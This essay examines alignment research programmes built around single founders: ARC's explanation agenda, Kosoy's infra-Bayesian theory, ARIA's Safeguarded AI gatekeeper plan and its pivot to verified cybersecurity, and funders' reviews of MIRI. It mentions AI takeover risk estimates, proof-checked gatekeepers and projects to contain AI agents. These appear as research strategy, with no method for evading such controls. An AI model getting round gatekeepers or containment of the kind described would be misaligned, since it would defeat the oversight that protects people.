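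Christiano returned as executive director in the second half of 2026, with Hilton as vice-president of research. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, including both men, and Christiano sits on its three-person board. In *Returning to ARC*, he advertises for a chief of staff to manage everything except the research direction. He plans to make the agenda his main focus for six months, though he also advises the US government one day a week. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment there on 9 September. The OpenAI Foundation says he has joined its board and its safety committee, and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Because ARC's programme depends on him, it also depends on how much time his other commitments leave.

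Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every surprising computational result has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists have generally found. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for something a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. He gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

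He calls this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6–12 months. MIRI never gave outsiders anything as definite about its 2017 directions. The forecast would be even more useful if ARC stated in advance which result on which network would make it give up.

### The learning-theoretic agenda and worst-case reasoning

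Kosoy had a mathematics degree and a long career in software when she came across papers on the mathematics of general intelligence. She began posting her ideas on LessWrong, and MIRI invited her to workshops and eventually started paying her, as she told Petillo. She asks what existing learning theory lacks as an account of agents, and wants to fill the gaps one by one until someone can prove, under clear assumptions, that a method of aligning an AI works.

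Infra-Bayesianism is the part she and Appel have developed furthest. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and it shifts its belief toward those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that the truth is on the list, which is impossible for an agent in the real world because the world is more complicated than anything the agent can compute and contains the agent itself.

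In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could work out. An ordinary hypothesis must assign probabilities to all of the bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain every distribution in which the predictable bits are 0, which leaves the others open. The agent can then learn the regular part and rely on it without assuming anything about the rest.

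To choose an action, the agent works out how well each action would do under the least favourable distribution in the set, and takes the action for which this worst case is best. If C is the set and u(a) is the payoff from action a, the value of the action is

V(a) = min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. To an infra-Bayesian agent, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, the lowest possible chance of heads, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4, the lowest possible chance of tails. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.45, would pay 0.44 for the bet on heads and lose 0.14 per bet on average if the true chance were 0.3. The infra-Bayesian avoids that loss but also misses good bets. If the true chance is 0.6, it would still refuse to pay 0.35 for the bet on heads, missing an average gain of 0.25. It can become less cautious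 as it learns, because it considers many such sets of probabilities and comes to favour narrower ones that fit what it sees.

Kosoy told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the idea of using sets of probabilities comes from "imprecise probability", which economists already used, although she had not read much of that work when she started. She and Appel mainly added the connection to learning agents, along with a more general mathematical object to replace the sets. They use a small puzzle to explain why they needed this object.

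An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In one, called COPY, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". On tails the agent should clearly say "tails", so it only has to plan what to say on heads:

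| Plan if the coin lands heads | Average reward in COPY | Average reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what it can still win, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst cases are equal, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it must remember how much it stood to earn if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS after weighting by the 50% chance of tails. The new objects store these numbers, which a plain set of probabilities can't, but they also make the theory harder to learn.

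The same method applies to Newcomb's problem, which MIRI had studied for years. In this problem, you can take box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B always holds $1,000. A very good predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. Kosoy and Appel consider one environment for each possible prediction, and add an imaginary rule that an agent who acts against the prediction gets an infinite reward. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores environments in which that would happen, because an infinite reward is never the worst case. In the remaining environments the prediction is right, so taking only box A pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The agent therefore takes only box A.

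One of the pair later wrote that this trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of more elegant mathematics. Two topics that other researchers had treated separately, limited knowledge and being predicted, turned out to need the same tools, which is the kind of coherence people hope for from a single architect. However, the judgement about elegance comes from someone who helped build the theory.

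### The cost of entry, and a move toward standard theory

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy warned in 2020 that readers would have to keep in mind many new concepts that build on one another, and could not get through the material in one sitting. Their introduction now carries a notice that they do not recommend it as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it with teaching in mind. In the years between, Shimi wrote his guide, Kosoy's group advertised a job helping to communicate the theory, and someone offered a $500 prize for explaining it in the language of game theory.

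The notice refers readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which has five parts, some of them from 2025. The second part covers ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and Gelb uses only plain sets of distributions until the last part, so a newcomer can learn the main idea before the more difficult objects. Still, the group went about five years without an introduction it was happy to recommend, and readers who learned the theory from the first introduction have had to relearn the notation.

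In April 2025 Kosoy announced a paper on "infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory". It builds on decision-estimation theory, a part of mainstream learning theory that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed from 2021. That theory measures how hard a decision problem is by comparing the reward a learner has to give up with the information it gains in return. Appel and Kosoy extended it to models that allow a set of distributions for each decision, and proved limits on how much such a learner must lose. Specialists can compare these limits with existing ones. Kosoy is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel and describes her doctoral research and the agenda as the same work, so academics outside the programme will have to judge at least part of it.

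They will judge the mathematics and not its bearing on alignment, but that is still much better than in 2020, when readers had to learn a private notation just to tell whether a theorem was interesting.

The programme has had more trouble with money. Kosoy sought funding for a third researcher on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, but raised nothing. She wrote in her request that her team of two, herself and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. That money came from the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 she invited students to apply for a three-month mentorship programme with two to four places, but cancelled it for that year because she could not fund it.

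An unsuccessful page on one website is weak evidence about the research, especially when five other funders had paid for that research. The cancelled mentorship may have mattered more, because having several newcomers work at once would have been the best test of Kosoy's claim that people can work on her agenda in parallel. The newcomers would also have become some of the few people able to criticize the theory with an insider's knowledge.

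### What three hand-picked cases can show

All three groups have at least one result that people outside the group can check and build on, but they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because they produced something, while a founder who worked alone for three years and gave up may have left only a few forum posts. Even in a random sample, three successes out of three would not be very surprising if only 40% of founders achieved as much, since the chance would be 0.4³, or about 6%. Because these groups are famous, the true rate could be far lower.

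The three groups are not independent cases either. MIRI helped pay for Kosoy's work, and her theory grew partly out of generalizing MIRI's logical induction. There is also no comparison group, because nobody gave similar money in 2013 to a team of theorists that wasn't built around one person's ideas. The closest comparison is Christiano's own career. He did his most widely used work at OpenAI, with many collaborators and constant experiments. That work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. But companies had an obvious use for the method, so it was likely to spread no matter who invented it.

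A few cases can still refute claims about what always happens. Founders can abandon a failing direction, as Yudkowsky and Soares did. Research can continue after a founder takes another job, at least if he keeps contributing. Outsiders can use results from a framework they don't accept.

In each group, outsiders seem to have used the work only after someone put it in terms that other specialists already knew. Garrabrant used bets and prices, ARC compares its estimates with random sampling, and Kosoy and Appel now prove the kind of bounds that learning theorists recognize. Those specialists don't have to decide whether the work will help align an AI, and none of the three groups has yet shown that it does. ARC may be the first to get evidence either way. If it still has no efficient way to find explanations for trained networks by late 2027, outsiders will have a clearer reason to doubt its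 approach than MIRI ever gave them to doubt the directions it abandoned in 2020.

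## Safeguarded AI: a public programme that changed its plan and its director

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of Kosoy's group, also committed £59 million to a plan by David Dalrymple. Under the plan, people would use powerful AI only to build systems that come with mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme, called Safeguarded AI, is the best-funded attempt so far to turn one person's alignment framework into working tools.

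ARIA builds its programmes around individuals. A Programme Director defines a vision, chooses the teams, and redirects them when something isn't working. Directors typically serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The model comes from the American defence research agency DARPA, and ARIA expects the time limit to make directors bolder. Dalrymple, a software engineer who had helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin, published his plan in February 2024.

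### What the guarantee would cover

Companies mostly decide whether a model is safe by asking it a long list of questions, or paying skilled people to try to elicit harmful behaviour, and releasing it if they find few enough problems. In *Safeguarded AI*, his founding plan for the programme, Dalrymple (2024) objected that such tests show little about prompts nobody has tried. They also require many trials when the acceptable risk is low. To be 95% confident that a system does harm in fewer than one use in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a failure, and the result applies only to uses like the ones in the test.

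Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

P(harm | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C in I

Here I is an infinite set of plausible situations, such as every combination of weather and demand that a power grid might face, and p is a limit that people choose in advance. Nobody can test infinitely many situations, but a proof can cover them, just as a proof that two odd numbers have an even sum covers every pair. As Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), this takes three components:

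- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

AI would do most of the work. Some models would help scientists write the world model, with people reviewing every change, and others would search for certificates. Nobody would have to trust the AI that finds a certificate, because a certificate is easier to check than to find. Similarly, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

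The obvious worry is that the world model could be wrong. Suppose a model of the grid assumes that no more than two power stations fail in the same hour. A controller could be proven to keep the lights on under that assumption, but the proof would not apply if a storm knocked out three stations. Dalrymple planned for software that compares incoming data with the model and flags any mismatch, and for a more cautious backup controller. These safeguards help only if the mismatch shows up in the data before the damage is done.

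Specifications can also be wrong. In an example from Dalrymple, the AI must have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This comparison excludes accidents the AI did not cause. But on a grid that needs constant balancing, doing nothing might cause a blackout. A controller that caused the same blackout would then meet the specification, because everybody it harmed would have been harmed anyway. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an illustration, and a later edition points readers to research on how to define harm. As with a Lean proof, only somebody who read the specification carefully would catch the mistake.

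Dalrymple's plan also had a political part. He hoped that one convincing demonstration would create a scientific consensus, and that governments and companies would then agree to use the most powerful AI only through gatekeepers. He thought agreement was realistic if the safer route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he assumed that the safer route was currently perceived as taking 30 years and delivering 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change those figures to 13 years and 6%.

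### One vision, divided among many teams

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, and gave each a sceptical claim to refute:

| Technical area | What the teams would build | Claim to refute |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software for using it | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world |
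| Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, finds the proofs and trains controllers that pass | A provably safe system would not be economically competitive |
| Applications | Working systems for uses such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Nobody would use provably safe AI even if it existed |

This was more than most founders offer, and much more than MIRI told outsiders about the research it began in 2017.

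The programme clearly passes the first two tests for a single architect, because Dalrymple supplied the core concepts and chose the problems and their order. The third test is who decides what counts as success, and he shared that power. The application teams would set the benchmarks for the machine-learning work, and users across the programme would review the interfaces. In the theory work, he planned to judge people largely by how much they built on each other's results and partly by subjective review.

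ARIA funded 22 theory projects. Most are at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, and one is Kosoy's. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the researchers were to produce one dissertation-length definition of the common language. Specialists in probability or the theory of programming languages could contribute without holding any particular view on the danger from AI. If ARIA published a record of who had built on whose results, that record would be unusually direct evidence about Soares's claim that researchers with their own visions don't stack.

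One small episode suggests that private frameworks may be easier to connect than they look. Dalrymple needed mathematics that could handle both known probabilities and ignorance. He noticed that Matteo Mio and two other computer scientists had already published a suitable structure, and that Kosoy and Appel, thinking only about AI safety, had independently found much the same one, called "homogeneous ultracontributions" in infra-Bayesianism. Someone who knew both fields could tell a funder that part of Kosoy's private notation described an object that other specialists already studied.

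The areas were less separate than the table suggests. The timetable in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, shows how much each team would depend on the others:

- By May 2026, the machine-learning organization would approve the requirements for the shared software.
- In September 2026, the theorists would hand over the full definition of the language.
- By September 2027, the programmers would finish the software, and the machine-learning organization would take over its maintenance.
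- By the end of 2027, two to four application teams would deliver products or real pilot deployments.

A theorist could prove a useful result whatever happened to the rest, but the programme as a whole needed the machine-learning organization.

### The call that ARIA stopped

On 25 June 2025 ARIA invited proposals for that organization. It would get a single grant of £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would help guide it as scientific director. It had to be a British non-profit with strong security, because methods for making AI follow any specification could also help people misuse it. ARIA ruled out companies and universities as hosts. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing.

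ARIA never chose a winner. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same in its tests. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the new organization would spend two years developing anyway.

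Dalrymple had still assumed that they had to complete the selection. He told both Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not choose nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, when they called him. Dalrymple says this happened close to the 1 October application deadline, so they had probably decided weeks before the public heard.

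Dalrymple himself judged that the work had lost most of its value, but someone else had to point out that he could act on that judgement. The technology officer could ask the question without understanding the mathematics, but he needed enough authority for a director to take it seriously. Kosoy's funders could refuse her next grant, but none of them had that kind of say in her plans.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

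ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding area, which it now calls tooling. Dalrymple had earlier planned to train special AI systems to use the tools, but now he wanted tools that any capable AI could use. Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, in which the strongest teams would have built complete products for physical systems such as grids. Teams from the first phase could finish their work on schedule, and ARIA said it might extend a few of their projects.

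ARIA gave a blunter reason for the second cancellation. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, and ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified that hypothesis. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems that go through it, so if comparable models are available elsewhere, people also need defences against unverified AI.

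This pointed toward cybersecurity. In the November interview, Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. He expected software to give quicker feedback than physical infrastructure, and speed mattered more now that he thought there was less time. DARPA's HACMS programme had already produced verified software that withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

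Proving such software correct has historically taken disproportionately more work as programs get larger, and ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of that work. In May 2026 it opened a call for teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, and for a "red team" to attack the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* put the red team's award at £2–3 million. By October ARIA was funding eight projects, including ways to contain AI agents and to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. It has since invited further proposals on a rolling basis, for teams that work in eight-week cycles.

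### A successor who was already there

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA described its programmes as "designed to outlive their founders" and presented the change as a normal part of its model. The timing fits that account, since he had served almost three years, the usual length of a first term. It also fits a founder stepping down because much of his original plan had been dropped, and the public statements don't show which reason mattered more.

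Ammann was an easy choice because she had founded the research organization PIBBSS, had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it officially began, and was effectively running it alongside Dalrymple. She knew the funded teams, so nobody had to spend a year learning the framework. By contrast, Hilton ran ARC for a time, but its founder has since returned to lead it.

The smooth handover is weaker evidence that an outsider could understand and correct the framework, because Ammann helped to shape it and Dalrymple, its architect, still advises her. The programme is also due to end in December 2027, so she has less than two years to change it in ways Dalrymple would not have.

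Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, dropped the machine-learning area and added cybersecurity to the applications. She judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She aims to make society more resilient by giving people tools to check software and other things that AI produces faster than anyone can review them.

### Which assumptions failed, and what survived

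Three assumptions in Dalrymple's original plan did not hold up. He expected to need a dedicated organization to develop the AI, thought companies might hold back dangerous models, and hoped for an international agreement. All three were about what other people would do, and only the first was close to his own field.

Because the programme had one architect, a single set of forecasts determined what the theorists, programmers and application teams would all be doing in 2027. A committee might have made the same forecasts in 2024. But if ARIA had spent the £59 million on several founders with different expectations about AI progress, some might have had plans that suited the faster pace.

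Later events give some support to Dalrymple's change of mind about the first assumption. Ammann points to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might take human engineers 2–17 weeks. But that was ordinary programming, and verifying a physical system may be much harder. Ammann still thinks it may be intractable to find an exact proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable, and hopes AI can instead learn compact certificates that a simple program can check.

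The programme was at its best in how it handled the money. ARIA had not signed the £18 million grant, so nearly all of it was still available for other uses. If ARIA had waited six months, it might have been paying a new organization, with staff and a board, to develop abilities that companies were already selling. Much of the loss fell on the applicants, some of whom had spent months designing institutions that nobody will now build and had persuaded other funders to promise them millions of pounds.

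ARIA can act this fast because the government designed it to be free of the usual bureaucracy, and that freedom has critics. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, questioned whether its grants to American companies served the British public, as the law requires. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams in the UK. Their investigation covered who gets the money, not the gatekeeper design. The account of why Safeguarded AI changed comes from ARIA and Dalrymple, who would both naturally prefer to describe the change as agility.

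The theory hardly changed. ARIA said it had not changed the contracts, funding or objectives of anyone in the scaffolding area, and Ammann's plan includes nearly the same common language as Dalrymple's. The intended users have changed, since Ammann expects AI agents to use the language more than people do. But the theorists' goal depended least on a forecast and needed the fewest changes, because a way to describe uncertain systems is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and whoever deploys it.

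Some application work may also last. One team, led by the founders of a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their work, which other researchers can use without needing permission. According to ARIA, the team is still working with industrial partners. A project at Oxford set out to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on a low-carbon grid (University of Oxford, 2025). Neither team will now get the second phase that Dalrymple had planned, in which a few groups would have turned such models into systems in daily use.

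The connections between the areas fared worse. The organization that was going to approve the software's requirements and maintain the code does not exist. Ammann's open questions now include maintenance after 2027 and who will set standards and govern the project. Splitting a vision among many teams protected the individual results, but it also created jobs that nobody was responsible for once one part was gone.

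Two of Dalrymple's three sceptical claims have also not been tested as he planned. Nobody built the machine-learning organization that would have shown whether provably safe systems can compete, and no application team will reach the full deployment he planned on a grid or in a supply chain. ARIA stopped for other reasons, so this does not show that the sceptics were right. But whether the gatekeeper would work for physical systems was unknown in 2024 and will probably still be unknown when the programme ends.

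The cybersecurity projects will test something narrower. A program runs on a machine that people designed, so its surroundings are much easier to describe than a city's power supply. Verified software could also protect people from an AI attack without aligning any AI with their intentions. Ammann acknowledges that her plan depends partly on other people's alignment work. How much AI can help with verification will depend on how reliable it is, and she is watching whether leading models stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

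But the new work is much easier for outsiders to judge. A professional attacker doesn't have to accept Dalrymple's framework, or even know about it, to break into a program. If attackers succeed against software with a valid proof, they will have found something its specification or threat model left out. Dalrymple asked the scaffolding teams to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, and such an attack would be a small but direct test of that claim.

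## How funders have tried to judge these programmes

ARIA employed Dalrymple, so its managers could question his plan whenever they had doubts. Private donors to alignment theory usually receive only a request for money, some papers that few people can follow, and a founder's explanation of why the work matters. MIRI's dealings with one small circle of funders, beginning in 2012, left an unusually full public record of how donors have coped with these limits.

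### Karnofsky asks for evidence

Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, had read most of what the institute had published and thought its case was wrong and poorly argued.

The institute wanted a theory that would ensure a very powerful AI had goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky's main technical objection was that nobody could test such a theory before relying on it. He estimated that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, switching on the AI would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when people get no feedback along the way. He also thought that a "tool" AI would be much safer than an "agent" that acts on its own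 calculations, a difference the institute had barely discussed. A tool AI calculates options and displays them, as Google Maps displays routes.

He knew that this argument was not airtight, so he also looked for signs that a donor could check without understanding the theory:

- He wanted impressive people to endorse the institute's specific arguments on the record. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but Karnofsky suspected that both disagreed with its views.
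- He wanted achievements that anyone could recognize, such as harmless inventions with commercial value.
- He wanted goals definite enough for the institute to miss them.
- He wanted competent management. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, in a year when its whole budget was $541,080.

A profitable invention would have shown that the staff were capable, but not that their theory was right, and developing it would have taken time away from the theory. Setting definite goals takes much less time, and a founder with an unusual theory can do it as easily as anyone else.

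Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read Karnofsky's draft and largely agreed with it. He thought each complaint was either correct or one that the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he and his colleagues listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, a donor database and several people checking the bank accounts. Muehlhauser had no management experience and had mostly read experts' recommendations and followed them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never been able to run the organization himself. He conceded less on the technical point, replying that calling a system a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right.

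The institute quickly fixed the problems a donor could see, but the argument about the theory remained unresolved. Karnofsky's technical judgement has had mixed success since then. He expected tools to be the normal form of AI, but companies have put a lot of effort into turning their models into agents.

Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied on the argument that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. If a donor accepts this argument, no evaluation can count against a programme, since cutting its estimated chance of success from 1% to 0.01% leaves the conclusion unchanged. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected the argument.

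### Five results and twelve reviewers

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, and was one of three people there deciding whether to support MIRI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made on agent foundations, and how much such progress would reduce the danger from AI.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write, since he was one of its four technical advisers, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Four of the results had been written up as papers. Two advisers read each paper, and Open Philanthropy commissioned external reviews from seven computer science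 professors and a graduate student.

The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. After a presentation, only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter. The advisers and the decision-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

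Before the outside reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published his forecasts along with his replies to the reviewers:

| Paper | Subject | Soares's forecast that an outside reviewer would call it good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Getting a proof-checking system to reason about systems like itself | 10% | Technically impressive |
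| *Optimal Predictors*, by Kosoy | Making good estimates with limited computing power | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Giving mathematical claims probabilities that respect the logic between them | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when results can arrive very late | 8% | Gaps in a proof, and little that was new |

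Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers considered the reviewed output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

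Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning still dominates the field, so they seem to have been right to worry about that case.

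Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with MIRI's papers. MIRI had written about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did, and it attracted people to the problem who would probably not otherwise have worked on it. MIRI's staff had also put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy valued intellectual diversity too. MIRI was unusually pessimistic, and a field benefits from some people looking for ways the standard approaches could fail.

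The remaining reason was doubt about the review itself. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy therefore kept funding MIRI, but would probably stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

The review had no control group. The same professors did not read five papers by another alignment group, or five good papers from an unfashionable area of computer science, so nobody knows how often those would have impressed them. Each paper also had only one or two outside reviewers, which is a small sample given how very mixed the reviews of Kosoy's paper were.

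### When both sides expect a bad review

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that the reviewers probably would not be impressed unless they had much more time to talk to its researchers, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, a bad review may show little about MIRI's progress.

Suppose a funder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time when there has been real progress and 90% of the time when there has not. A bad review then lowers the funder's estimate only to 47%. A good review is twice as likely after real progress, so it raises the estimate to 67%. These numbers are invented, though the 80% matches Soares's forecast for *Inductive Coherence*. They show that a good review can be informative even when a bad one would provide almost no information.

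In comments that Soares published with his own, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect bad reviews of MIRI's work. He thought that techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, which might take three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." In his view, MIRI's solutions looked difficult where its researchers were still confused and grasping at complicated results. Open Philanthropy had asked its outside reviewers how hard the results were to get, which by Yudkowsky's standard was a poor measure of their value.

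He may be right about where good ideas come from. But many simple ideas are simple because they lack substance, and a reviewer who can't tell them from the good ones can't help a donor. Yudkowsky himself measured progress by whether researchers had posed a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was open. Outsiders can judge that, although it may take years to find out whether anyone takes up the problem.

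The reviewers were more useful on narrower questions. Soares gave the paper on proof-checking only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got one. He also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone thought the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* was incorrect. A reviewer found that its main proof, as written, did not establish the result, but could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Outside experts could therefore tell whether a proof worked and how many people could have produced it.

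The reviewers had more trouble with how the papers fitted together. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to make probabilities respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* describes a way to learn from patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of π. Soares thought neither paper was especially compelling alone. He was interested because the simplest methods for the two tasks did not combine, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. He considered the two papers a single result, but the reviewers assessed them separately.

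Reviewing a coherent programme one paper at a time can hide why each paper matters. MIRI (2016) remained more confident than the reviewers that both papers were steps in the right direction, because by then it had logical induction. It accepted that it might have explained the papers badly, or that nobody could have seen their importance from the papers alone. Funders should therefore let the founder choose which papers are reviewed together, so that three papers forming one argument go to the same reader. Soares had also suggested a paper on how agents can predict one another, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because the paper did not meet some of its other criteria.

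The reviewers and MIRI also disagreed about what research the world needed. One adviser's example of good work in the area concerned Q-learning, a popular learning algorithm that tends to be too optimistic about how well things will go. Researchers had found this fault and corrected it. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile, but expected other people to do such work without MIRI. He wanted to pick "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", questions that did not suit the methods of any established subfield. A programme that chooses its problems this way will usually look odd to a professor from one of those subfields.

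Soares thought two deeper disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. One was how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The other was whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. None of the theorems in the five papers helps to answer either question, so even an expert could not have settled them by checking proofs. The second question has since become easier to answer, and the answer is unfavourable to MIRI, because the leading AI systems are still products of deep learning.

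Soares said he would have been very surprised by a reviewer who understood exactly why MIRI cared about a problem, understood the result, and still concluded that the result was irrelevant to the problem. A funder could try to get reviews this well informed by asking each reviewer to explain the founder's reasoning back to the founder, and counting only the verdicts of those who succeed.

Halfway through the 2016 review, Dewey wrote a summary of his understanding, and Soares saw that he had failed to get many of his points across. Soares blamed himself for answering Dewey's questions about which specific disaster each piece of research would prevent, when MIRI did not choose its research that way. One critic found this defence itself worrying. He said that if a sympathetic specialist could not grasp the case in 100 hours, MIRI was starting to look less like a research group and more like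 a mystical tradition.

### Dewey's 10% and the grant of 2017

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of MIRI's attempt to describe, completely and from first principles, how an ideal AI should reason and decide. He gave this work a 20% chance of significantly helping people building the first advanced AI systems, if it reached maturity and researchers did little else on alignment. He lowered the figure to 10% after allowing for other approaches. He was particularly hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which might leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

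He had looked for a case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped someone design or fix a real AI system, but found none. He said an example would do more than almost anything else to change his mind. He also noticed that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work, although several prominent ones had taken up other problems MIRI had raised.

Dewey tested that second point against a case he knew. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a real advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought so, yet it had won little support in the profession. Good work by MIRI could therefore go unappreciated. But he knew of no similar group vouching for the rest of MIRI's theory, so he still counted the lack of advocates against it.

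Soares replied that basic theory helps with many failures at once, and that small mistakes early in a design can be hard to undo. He compared such mistakes to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

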